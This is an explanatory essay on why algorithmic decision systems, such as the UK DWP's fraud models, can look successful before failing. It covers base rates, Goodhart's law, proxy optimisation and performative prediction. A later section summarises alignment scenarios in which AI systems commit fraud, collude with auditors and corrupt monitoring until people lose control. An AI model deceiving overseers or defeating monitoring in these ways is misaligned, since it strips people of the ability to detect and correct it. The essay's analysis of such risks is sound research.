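# How algorithmic decision-support and governance systems fail, and whether they look successful first

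## What these systems do and what counts as success or failure

Governments, hospitals, courts and companies use software to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. A hospital program may rank patients by their risk of infection, a court program may score defendants before a bail hearing, and a benefits office may screen claims for fraud. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021), a survey that concentrates on American local government, describes uses from waste collection to judges' pretrial decisions. Software is a decision-support system if it scores, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides, and an automated decision system if its output takes effect without a person deciding the case.

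The ambition is old. Levy and colleagues recount how the RAND Corporation, a think tank that began by doing research for the US Air Force, took its methods to city governments in the decades after 1948. Today's tools reach further. One program applies the same procedure to every case, so a flaw in that procedure repeats in every case.

### One request, from data to outcome

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for people of working age. A new claimant who cannot wait for the first payment can ask for an advance of up to the estimated amount of that payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024-25. It screens the requests with a statistical model. The DWP's public record of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, sets out most of the steps.

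When a request arrives, the benefit's computer system sends data from the claim to the model, which returns a score estimating the probability that the request is fraudulent. Analysts trained the model on characteristics of past claims and the recorded outcomes of past advances. The score has no effect until somebody sets a threshold above which a request counts as high risk. DWP staff review requests above the threshold, according to the legal magazine Counsel. A lower threshold would catch more fraud but also hold up more honest claimants.

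An employee then reviews the information and approves or declines the request. The employee does not see the score or know that the model picked the case, and the queue includes some cases only for comparison. These precautions help prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence warrants rejecting it. If the employee approves a flagged request, the median payment arrives one day later than it would have without the flag. If the employee declines it, the claimant can appeal or ask again. Because a person makes each decision, this is a decision-support system. It would be an automated decision system if a high score alone triggered a refusal.

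Fraud is the department's target, meaning the outcome an institution wants to predict or improve. But no field in the claim data records whether a request is fraudulent. The Department for Work and Pensions (2025), in a fairness assessment also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, therefore counts a flag as correct when the employee refuses payment. Refusal is a reasonable proxy, or measurable stand-in, for fraud, though the look of the paperwork can mislead an employee into refusing an honest request or approving a fraudulent one.

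Ground truth is the correct answer in a case, established independently of the system. It costs more to get. A specialist team at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) checks a sample of benefit claims for the department's yearly statistics, as its *Fraud and error in the benefit system* explains. By that method, fraud took 6.8% of Universal Credit spending in 2025-26, according to the *Report on Accounts* (2026) by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. Even this method involves judgement. An overpayment counts as fraud on suspicion of fraudulent intent, without proof. Since 2018-19 the auditor has also disputed how the DWP classifies some honest mistakes. Where the DWP's own files already showed a claimant's other benefits, the auditor thinks the error is the department's, not the claimant's.

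Choosing what a system should predict is a policy decision. Levy and colleagues give the example of a tool in Santa Clara County, California, that predicts which homeless people will cost public services most in the coming year, so that the county can house them first. The people who cost most may also be those in greatest need, but ranking by cost may give lower priority to young people who cost little now and will suffer and cost a great deal later. Such a tool can predict costs very well and still direct housing to the wrong people.

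Training on past outcomes can also create a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data later used to train or judge it. If staff examined only the requests that the model flagged, fraud among the others would never enter the records, and the next version of the model would treat such requests as safe. The DWP limits this problem by also sending staff a random sample of low-risk requests, although the outcome of each check is still an employee's decision, which may be wrong.

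The department's figures support different verdicts on this model. In its fairness assessment, the department reports that staff confirm fraud 2.9 times as often among high-risk requests as in a comparison sample of low-risk and high-risk requests, mixed "in equal proportions". (If that phrase meant equal numbers, the ratio could never exceed 2, so the department presumably draws the same fraction of each group.) It also credits the model with helping to more than halve the estimated scale of advances fraud. But Peter Schofield, then the department's most senior official, told a parliamentary committee by letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 requests that staff refused (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). The department had no formal programme of random enquiries to measure what proportion of requests were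 fraudulent. It estimated the fraud at £20 million to £85 million in 2021-22 and at £0 to £60 million in 2024-25. Those ranges overlap, so on their own they do not establish that fraud fell between the two years.

An average can also hide groups for whom a system works badly. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44 but, once flagged, only 0.58 times as likely to be refused. The department concluded that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and decided to retrain it.

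Success also needs a point of comparison. Coglianese argues in *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning* that the alternative to a digital system is always the existing human process, with its own errors, biases and delays, not a perfect decision-maker. Before the DWP used the model and other data checks, every Universal Credit claimant had to attend a face-to-face appointment before receiving an advance. A fair assessment would compare the model with those appointments on how much fraud each missed, what each cost, and how long honest people waited.

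### Rules, statistical models and language models

Three kinds of software do this work. The first is a fixed rule, whose condition a person writes in advance. In October 2026, the DWP first required banks to flag benefit claimants' accounts that meet set indicators of savings or time abroad. Universal Credit has a general savings limit of £16,000, as IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?* (2026) explains, and a flag prompts further checks by staff. The second is a statistical model, such as the one for advances, in which a training procedure uses past cases to set the weight of each characteristic. The third is a language model, a statistical model trained on large amounts of text that can summarise a case file, draft a letter or recommend an action in words. Simple software can fail as badly as complicated software. When Stanford's medical centre put senior administrators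 ahead of frontline workers for Covid-19 vaccines, staff blamed a "very complex algorithm", but Levy and colleagues point out that the algorithm had carried out the rules that people had chosen.

### Why an accurate system can be wrong about most of the people it flags

The base rate is the share of cases that have what a system is meant to detect. When it is low, ordinary measures of accuracy are misleading. Suppose an office receives 100,000 claims, 2% of them fraudulent. Its system catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

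| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| All claims | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

The system classifies 1,800 fraudulent and 93,100 honest claims correctly, which makes it 94.9% accurate. Yet 4,900 of its 6,700 flags, or 73%, are false positives, meaning honest claims wrongly flagged as fraud. A system that flagged nothing would catch no fraud but would be 98% accurate, because 98,000 of the 100,000 claims are honest.

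With *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of fraudulent claims that the system catches and *f* for the share of honest claims that it flags, the share of flags that are correct is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Here that is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or about 27%. If *s* and *f* stay the same but the base rate rises to 20%, as might happen if an office first tried the system on claims that already looked suspicious, the share of correct flags rises to 82%. A trial on an unusually suspicious group can therefore show a much higher share of correct flags than the same system will achieve on other claims.

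The formula requires the share of claims that are fraudulent, but official figures often give a share of money, like the 6.8% for Universal Credit. The two can differ widely if fraudulent claims are larger or smaller than average. The DWP's ratio of 2.9 is also hard to interpret without a base rate. It would mean that 97 flags in 100 were wrong if 1% of requests in the comparison sample were fraudulent, but only 42 in 100 if 20% were.

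Another DWP system performed much worse in use than in its pilot. The department justified applying an algorithm to all Housing Benefit claimants by citing a pilot in which two-thirds of high-risk cases involved a wrong payment, according to *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) by Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group. Over three years of real use, two-thirds of the claims it flagged were legitimate, and more than 200,000 people were investigated needlessly, according to official figures reported in The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). A lower base rate of wrong payments outside the pilot could explain the difference, as could a change in the software or in how staff judged cases. The two percentages alone are not enough to tell which.

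Whether a high share of false positives amounts to failure depends on what the institution set out to achieve and on what a flag does to people, such as causing a day's delay or stopping a benefit. In the DWP's Targeted Case Review, staff re-examine existing Universal Credit claims. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that the programme saved an estimated £581 million between 2022-23 and 2024-25, more than the £525 million expected. But in 2024-25 only 20% of the claims reviewed turned out to be incorrect, below the 24% the department had expected. The department is now testing a machine-learning model to choose claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Whether that test counts as a success will depend on whether the department's goal is to save more money or to find errors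 in a higher share of reviews.

### Three claims in one

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, lists the Housing Benefit system as *Incident 738*. According to the entry, the system succeeded in a pilot and then fell short in the real world. Many accounts of failed systems follow this pattern, which could suggest a general rule that such systems look successful before they break down. The rule contains three claims that need to be tested separately.

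- **Early indicators are favourable.** In a trial or soon after launch, the measures that the institution watches look good. Documents from the time can confirm this. Recollections after a scandal are weaker evidence.
- **Breakdown comes later.** The system stops meeting its purpose some time after those good results. To test this, one has to date the start of the damage as well as its discovery, and years may separate the two.
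- **The early success hides or causes the breakdown.** It hides the breakdown if a healthy savings figure persuades managers that there is nothing to look into. It causes the breakdown if a good trial persuades them to extend the system to new groups, or to drop a safeguard that had made the trial work.

The claim that early success hides and causes later failure is the hardest to establish, because good early results would often precede breakdown even if the two were unrelated. Institutions tend to abandon systems that look bad in the first months, so most systems still running after three years looked good early on. Those that break down in the fourth year will therefore mostly have looked successful first, but so will those that never break down. A better test is to compare how often systems with excellent early results and systems with middling ones break down. In a single case, the most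 convincing evidence is a record showing that managers made a decision because of the early results and that this decision led to the failure.

### Five courses a system can take

| Course | What happens | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain then decay | The system really works at first and later stops working | Independent measurements that start high and fall |
| Hidden harm | The system does damage from the start while the chosen measure looks good | Ground truth for the earliest cases that contradicts the measure |
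| Pilot pass, rollout failure | The system does well in a trial and badly after the institution extends or changes it | The same measure at both stages, and a record of what changed |
| Immediate failure | People see the system fail as soon as it is in use | Bad results or a wave of complaints in the first weeks |
| Sustained success | The system keeps meeting its purpose | Repeated independent measurements that stay good, set against the alternative |

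Gain then decay and hidden harm look the same from outside, because in both the official figures are good for a while and problems come to light later. To tell them apart, investigators have to re-examine a sample of cases from the first months. If those early decisions were already wrong, the case is one of hidden harm. If they were right, something changed afterwards, and possible causes include drift (a change in the world or the data that makes a fixed model less accurate over time) and feedback loops.

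When a bad rollout follows a good pilot, the pilot may also have been a hidden failure that looked good only because it relied on a flawed measure. It also matters whether the institution changed the system between the pilot and the rollout. The UK's tax authority did so when it removed an employment check from its screening of Child Benefit claimants, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

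Sustained success is difficult to prove, partly because of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts because people act on it. For example, the DWP has a model that identifies child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down so that caseworkers can step in. When they succeed, the payments continue and the prediction turns out false, so scoring the model by how often its warnings came true would penalise it for successful interventions. The department instead estimates that the project keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*. This is a better measure because it concerns the payments that families depend on, but it is still the department's own estimate, and sustained success requires others to find the same result repeatedly.

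Outside scrutiny does not always produce evidence that others can check. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the rights of European citizens in the UK, looked into possible discrimination by the advances model and took no further action. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA states that it was reassured partly by classified information.

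### What different kinds of evidence can settle

A list of failures cannot show how often systems fail, because a failure rate also requires the total number of systems in use. Fifty failures among 60 systems would be alarming, but 50 among 5,000 might compare well with ordinary administration. In *Automated Decision-Making in Government and the Risk to Democratic Norms*, Recanati (2024) reviews troubled programmes in Australia, Poland, Jordan, Argentina and the Netherlands, and infers that such systems have a record of worsening discrimination. The cases show that serious harm has happened under very different governments, but not how common it is.

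The total number of these systems is usually unknown. Britain's public register of government algorithms held only 125 records in March 2026, of which 11 mentioned fraud, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026). People also disagree about what counts as a system. Levy and colleagues describe a New York City task force that spent its first months unable to agree on what an automated decision system was, and whether a spreadsheet could be one.

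Lists of failures are also a biased sample. Reporters rarely cover a system that works for ten years, or one that fails in its first week and is dropped. Lessons from dropped projects may not spread even within an organisation, and the National Audit Office had to recommend that the DWP share internally what it learned from innovations it did not take forward. The systems most likely to be listed are those that lasted long enough to harm many people, and a disproportionate number of these looked good at first. Collections of cases are therefore much more useful for identifying the ways a system can fail than for estimating how likely failure is.

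Other kinds of evidence also have limits. Formal theory can prove that early gains turn into losses under stated assumptions, but not that a particular benefits office meets those assumptions. Experiments can isolate a cause by changing one thing at a time, but they are usually short and participants have little at stake. Auditors of a pilot can compare the trial and rollout in detail, but only for one system. Builders know a system's early numbers and how it works, but they also choose which stories to tell. Official inquiries can obtain documents that show what managers knew and when, but governments seldom open an inquiry into something that went well. Follow-up studies of systems in use measure what happened under real conditions, but without a comparison group they cannot show what would have happened otherwise. These studies test the general rule most directly when researchers choose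 the systems before anyone knows how they turned out.

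## Theory: why pursuing a measurable stand-in can help first and harm later

An institution that cannot observe its target must use a proxy, as the DWP does when it counts a refused advance as a fraud. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes this alongside the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued, also in the 1970s, that the more a society relies on a number for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the number and the more its use will distort the process it is meant to monitor.

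Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less informative when people pursue it as a target. Campbell's law adds that pursuing it can also damage what it was meant to measure. If teachers drill pupils for a test, for example, the results stop showing who has learned what, and the pupils may also learn less. Neither law includes an early period of success, so explaining why one might occur requires a model.

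### A score that keeps rising

Suppose a school spends x hours a week on test practice. Its test score is M = 10x, and the true value to its pupils is V = 10x − x². Practice teaches them something (the 10x) but crowds out other lessons (the x²). The loss from crowding out is small at first and grows faster with each added hour.

| Hours of practice (x) | Score (M) | True value (V) |
|---|---|---|
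| 3 | 30 | 21 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 |
| 8 | 80 | 16 |
| 12 | 120 | −24 |

Each extra hour of practice adds 10 to the score. After x hours, the true value changes at a rate of 10 − 2x per hour, so it rises until five hours and falls after that. Beyond ten hours, the pupils would be better off with no practice.

Even a school that measured true value independently would conclude from early data that its score was an excellent measure. At one, two and three hours, the scores are 10, 20 and 30 and the values are 9, 16 and 21, a correlation of 0.995. A straight line through those three values predicts a value of about 75 at twelve hours, but the true value is −24. The only warning is that each hour adds less value than the last (9, 7, then 5), and ordinary variation between classes could easily hide that.

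Whether a school appears to succeed also depends on what it is compared with. At eight hours of practice the true value is 16, so an evaluator who compared the school with one that did no practice would report a success, even though the pupils would do better with five hours.

Nothing in this model depends on time. A school that stays at three hours keeps its gain permanently, and one that starts at twelve does harm in the first week. For early success to be followed by breakdown, something must increase x. Good early scores could do that if the head teacher responded to them by adding hours.

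### Choosing the highest scores

A proxy can also mislead when nobody changes their behaviour, simply because people pick whatever scores best. Let the proxy be P = V + noise, where V and the noise are independent, follow the normal distribution (the bell curve) and centre on zero. The expected true value, given the score, is

E[V | P] = P × var(V) / (var(V) + var(noise)),

where var stands for variance, a measure of spread. The fraction is the covariance of V and P divided by the variance of P. The covariance is just var(V), because the noise is unrelated to V.

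If value and noise vary equally, the expected true advantage is half the measured one. If an agency runs twenty pilots and extends the one that scored 10 points above average, it should expect a true advantage of 5 points. A repeat measurement would find 5 on average, even if the software, staff and claimants stayed the same. This alone may explain some disappointing rollouts. Choosing the top scorer is still the right decision, because a higher score always means a higher expected value in this case.

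That reassurance depends on the bell curve. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values far more often. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse a case in which true value lies between 0 and 1 while the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed form. As an institution raises the minimum score it accepts, the expected true value of what it accepts first rises, then drops sharply, and ends at the level random choice would give.

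This is because a score of 50 must then consist almost entirely of error. A candidate worth 1 needs an error of 49 to reach it, and a candidate worth 0 needs an error of 50. If the errors follow a power law, those two errors are about equally likely, so the score carries almost no information about the candidate. If they follow a bell curve of ordinary width, the smaller error is far more likely, so extreme scores still tend to belong to better candidates.

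For a proxy whose overall correlation with true value is 0.99, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting no more narrowly than the top 14% if the errors are heavy-tailed. Selecting the top 1% safely with such errors would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normal, their rough formula implies that the 0.99 proxy would stay useful down to about the top one in 50 billion. A validation study that reports only a correlation therefore gives little idea of how narrowly an institution can safely select on the score.

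Results can be worse when errors depend on true value. If errors have the heaviest tail among the worst candidates, as they might where the least suitable applicants have the most reason to fake their records, expected true value can fall without limit, even if errors average zero at every level of true value. But if true value has a heavier tail than the errors, the very highest scores become more trustworthy. Which tail is heavier is an empirical question, and a short trial will contain few of the extreme cases needed to answer it.

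El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a small simulation of software that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it shows. The measure underestimated that drift. Across 100,000 settings, the measure's correlation with true value was 0.8, but the setting with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true value of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting. They call the example suggestive rather than compelling evidence about real systems, which is fair because they chose how much the measure underestimated the drift.

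### Leaving out part of what matters

Many proxies are incomplete rather than noisy. The cost of a patient's care leaves out illness that nobody treated, and money saved leaves out payments wrongly refused. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved a theorem about such proxies, and Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* restates and examines it.

The model describes a state of the world as a list of features, such as the speed and accuracy of a benefits office. All the features draw on a limited budget, and each has a floor below which it cannot fall. The proxy counts only some of the features. According to the theorem, pushing the proxy to its maximum drives every omitted feature to its floor. Suppose the proxy counts speed but omits accuracy, and accuracy is still above its floor. The office could cut accuracy slightly and spend the savings on speed. That would raise the proxy, so it was not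 yet at its maximum.

Neth gives a numerical example with two goods, x and y. Total value is x + y, the budget constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither good can fall below zero, and the proxy counts only x. The highest attainable total is 6.64, with about 3.32 of each good. Maximising the proxy gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25.

Whether that is a loss depends on the starting point. If x and y both start at 3, the total is 6. If the office spends its spare budget on x before it takes anything from y, the total rises to 6.58 and then falls to 4.25, an early gain followed by harm. If both start at 2, the same procedure raises the total from 4 to 6 before it falls to 4.25. An evaluator who saw only the first and last totals in this second case would report a small improvement.

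Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concluded that, under a further mathematical condition, overoptimisation is guaranteed. Neth objects that their result also needs the floors to be low enough, which they may not be. The condition also excludes any measure of value that has a worst possible level. Neth proposes replacing it with a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted feature is above its floor today and that every attainable state with that feature at its floor would be worse than today. When this holds, pursuing the proxy to the end leaves people worse off than when they began. Actual Balance holds if the starting point is (3, 3), but not if it is (2, 2).

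Neth finds the condition plausible because present arrangements are usually at least somewhat balanced. That judgement will be wrong for some offices. If the existing human process is bad enough, even a crude proxy pursued to its limit can improve on it.

### When a proxy stays harmless

Under the same mathematics, a proxy does no harm when the measured feature is worth more than the omitted features it displaces. For example, if total value is x + 2y, the budget is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y, maximising the proxy also maximises total value. The theorem also requires omitted features to compete with measured ones for the same budget. If courtesy uses none of an office's budget, nobody has a reason to cut it.

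High floors limit the damage in the remaining cases. A legal minimum standard of accuracy would work as a floor if somebody enforced it by checking decisions independently. An institution can also limit the pressure, as a school does by stopping at five hours. Neth recommends stopping when true value starts to fall, then looking for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether true value is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell, because harm may arrive late and other causes may push value up or down at the same time.

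Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that a proxy that always tracks the most and least important features at the current margin can lead to the best state. Building such a proxy requires measuring every feature and its effect on true value, and an institution that could do that would have little need for a proxy. Using several proxies at once helps, but only with features that at least one of them captures.

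Neth's results also concern the long run and don't include a timescale, so a benefits office can't use them to predict whether its proxy will fail in two years or two hundred.

### Institutions that improve on every measure

Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), applied the idea to a whole society in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the fact that trial and error works well for goals that can be measured quickly. A campaign can test which message wins a voter over, but it can't test in the same way whether that vote will help create the society the voter wants. Machine learning can try vastly more strategies than people can, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well society achieves easily measured goals and how well it achieves all others.

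Institutions then pursue these proxies. Police forces reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security, but on Christiano's account they eventually do so by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Companies that measure their value to consumers by profit end up manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. For a while people notice such problems and correct the proxies, but as the system grows more complex, the corrections are themselves left to trial and error aimed at something measurable. Many people do get richer in the meantime, and Christiano thinks there may be no point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

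His *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) works through the correcting step in detail. Investment software puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and an automated factory colludes with its auditors to produce a good quarterly report. People sensibly respond by penalising gains that later prove fraudulent, auditing the auditors and adding more cameras. These repairs work for a long time. But machines come to build the sensors and assess the warnings, until people cannot tell real warnings from false ones. The monitoring then breaks down, and no report shows it. Christiano describes the outcome as worse than he expects.

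*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that any single AI system has a faulty goal. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can run without people's labour, taxes and cooperation. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI does most of the work, other governments could be in the same position, even if every AI system does exactly what its user asked.

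The usual measures could look excellent throughout. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less crime, less petty corruption, higher tax revenue and more efficient services. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to recommend, draft and explain laws. Protest has less effect because the government no longer needs the protesters. Economic output grows, and people may stay wealthy while losing their say over what the economy produces. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise in the early years of automation and collapse before automation is complete.

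### How strong the case is

Kulveit and colleagues argue that one part of society cannot be relied on to correct another, because a correction can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, those people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. This example shows how one remedy could backfire, but not that every remedy would.

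In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects more broadly that feedback in such scenarios only ever makes matters worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, which could slow or reverse the process. This objection weakens the prediction more than the mechanism, because people have to notice a harm before they can oppose it, and the scenarios are about harms that the usual figures do not reveal.

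Christiano describes what failure would look like, but his argument does not by itself show that failure is likely. In the comments under the essay, he wrote that his median expectation is that people will solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, also commenting there, doubted that the partial failure in the essay would last. He argued that people with reasonably well-behaved AI would use it to build better AI and undo the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to do so would go on to lose almost all control.

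A further objection is that some proxies fail without helping first. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* recounts how the mathematician George Dantzig, who invented a method for solving large optimisation problems in the 1940s, used it to plan his own diet. The computer prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, it prescribed 200 bouillon cubes a day, and several attempts later he went back to common sense. The proxy failed at once and harmlessly because Dantzig could see what the diet contained. An official looking at a rising savings figure may not be able to see how the people behind it are affected.

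Much less of this theory has been measured than argued. The theorems are proved, but their assumptions are open to dispute. The rise and fall does appear in experiments. Neth cites Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who trained AI systems against a simplified reward and observed similar curves. Nobody has measured the later steps, in which whole institutions lose their aims and people fail to notice or cannot recover. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures showing that labour's share of American output has stayed near 60% for over a century, which supports their account of how the economy works now but is not evidence of the decline they fear. They propose tracking AI's share of output and the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make.

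*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of influence together with the lasting absence of any realistic means to restore it, so a fall in human influence alone would not meet the definition. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines disempowerment in individuals' actual use of language models, which it treats as less permanent and structural than the process described in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

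The closest thing to evidence about governments is *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026), which compares countries between 2016 and 2024. Countries with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu suggests that such administrations may absorb failures internally, so the public sees fewer of them even when the underlying risk is no lower. They may also fail less often. Niu calls the analysis a plausibility probe, and counts of public incidents cannot separate the two explanations. Independent checks on a random sample of decisions in each country could separate them, because they would find errors whether or not anyone had reported them.

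## Theory: predictions that change the data used to judge them

A system can mislead even when it predicts exactly what an institution cares about, because people act on the prediction and change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that judges a borrower to be risky and charges more interest, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong, as when a navigation service forecasts light traffic on a road and drivers switch to that road and fill it.

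The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, recount the 1954 reply by Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon. A forecast of 0% cannot be too high, and a forecast of 100% cannot be too low. So if the outcome changes with the forecast without sudden jumps, some forecast from 0% to 100% must come true even after it is published, though publishing it can still make matters worse.

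### Retraining until the predictions come true

Suppose 10% of a bank's borrowers would default if the bank made no predictions. The bank raises its interest rates when it expects more defaults, and higher interest causes more of them, so acting on a predicted default rate of θ raises the actual default rate to 10% + 0.5θ. The bank trains its first model on old records, which show a 10% default rate. It trains each later model on the defaults that occurred while the previous model was in use.

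| Model | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 15% | 5 |
| Second | 15% | 17.5% | 2.5 |
| Third | 17.5% | 18.75% | 1.25 |
| Fourth | 18.75% | 19.4% | 0.6 |
| In the limit | 20% | 20% | 0 |

Each model is more accurate than the last, but more borrowers default under it. The final model is exactly right on average, but the default rate has doubled. A bank that monitored only prediction error would report steady improvement. If the effect were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the same procedure would end with every borrower defaulting and the model correctly predicting every default.

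Perdomo and colleagues describe this process in general terms, writing θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using it. A model is performatively stable if no other model would better fit the data that its use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. In the example, the stable model is the one that predicts 20%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data an institution collects while using one never contradict it.

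A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data it produces. With squared error, the optimal model in the example predicts that nobody will default. It is wrong about the 10% who do, so its average squared error is 0.10. The stable model's error is 0.16, because a 20% risk leaves more uncertainty about each borrower than a 10% risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore distinguish between predicting well by learning how people behave now and predicting well by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Steering helps borrowers in this example, but with an effect of 0.9, the optimal model predicts that everyone will default, and everyone does. The definitions of stability and optimality don't include whether people are better off.

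The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, wherever it starts:

ε < γ/β.

- **ε (sensitivity)** limits how far the data can move when the model changes. It uses the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability one would have to shift, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. In the example ε is 0.5, because raising the prediction by 10 points raises the default rate by 5.
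- **γ (strong convexity)** measures how steeply the loss, the numerical penalty for errors, curves upwards around the best model. A high γ means that the data single out one model clearly.
- **β (smoothness)** limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model change. A high β means that a small change in the data can move the best model a long way.

For squared error, (y − θ)², the slope with respect to θ is 2(θ − y), so β and γ are both 2 and the limit for ε is 1. The theorem also guarantees that each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. That multiplier is 0.5 here, which matches the table, where the distance falls from 10 points to 5 and then 2.5.

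With an effect of 1.2, the condition fails and the predictions keep rising, from 10% to 22%, 36%, 54% and so on, until every borrower defaults. Retraining can also alternate between predictions without ever settling. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is certain when the predicted probability is below one half and impossible otherwise, so each new model predicts the opposite of the last. They also show that retraining can fail if any one of the theorem's assumptions does not hold. An institution can rarely check the condition in advance, because it does not know how people will respond to a model it has not used yet.

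### Warnings that come true and warnings that people heed

In medicine, a prediction can lead doctors to withhold the treatment that would have proved it wrong. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that treats all its end-stage cancer patients with radiotherapy and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and stops treating the patients with the worst prospects, who have fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helps, and the patients still being treated do not benefit.

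Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with each type of tumour. When it treats everyone, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survive for six months. After the change, 60 and 20 survive. Researchers often judge such a model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart, so someone monitoring it would see an improvement even though 20 more patients had died.

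Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model can be harmful and self-fulfilling in this way no matter how well it performed on past records. In their numerical experiments, this happened without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

They also proved a result about calibration, a second common measure. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients whose risk it puts at 30% go on to have the outcome. If a model is calibrated on past records and stays calibrated once doctors use it, then the doctors either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only for patients on whom treatment has no effect. Either way, the model was useless for choosing treatments. The bank's final model is consistent with this result, because it is calibrated only to the default rate that the bank's own models produced.

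In the opposite case, a warning looks wrong because someone acted on it, as when DWP caseworkers rescue a child maintenance arrangement. Suppose a model sorts patients into 100 at high risk, with a 40% chance of a heart attack, and 100 at low risk, with a 10% chance. Doctors treat the high-risk group, and its rate falls to 15%. The model has helped prevent 25 heart attacks, but its AUC has dropped from 0.70 to 0.56 because the two groups' rates are now much closer. If the hospital withdrew the model for poor performance, the high-risk group's rate would rise again.

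A rising or falling AUC can therefore mean either benefit or harm. In a simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues can distinguish the two using three facts: whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, whether doctors previously treated everyone or nobody, and whether the AUC rose or fell. For example, if the outcome is survival and everyone used to receive treatment, a rise means harm. Their setting has only one yes-or-no characteristic, and few hospitals treat everyone or nobody, so the rule is more a warning than a practical test. They recommend monitoring patients' outcomes and treatment as well as accuracy. They would prefer that hospitals give randomly chosen staff access to the model and compare their patients with those of other staff. The American and European regulatory guidance they reviewed concentrated on predictive performance.

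### Outcomes that nobody observes

An institution often learns the outcome only in the cases its system selected, a problem known as selective labels. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that employers see only how the people they hired perform. Courts likewise learn whether a prisoner reoffends only if they release that prisoner.

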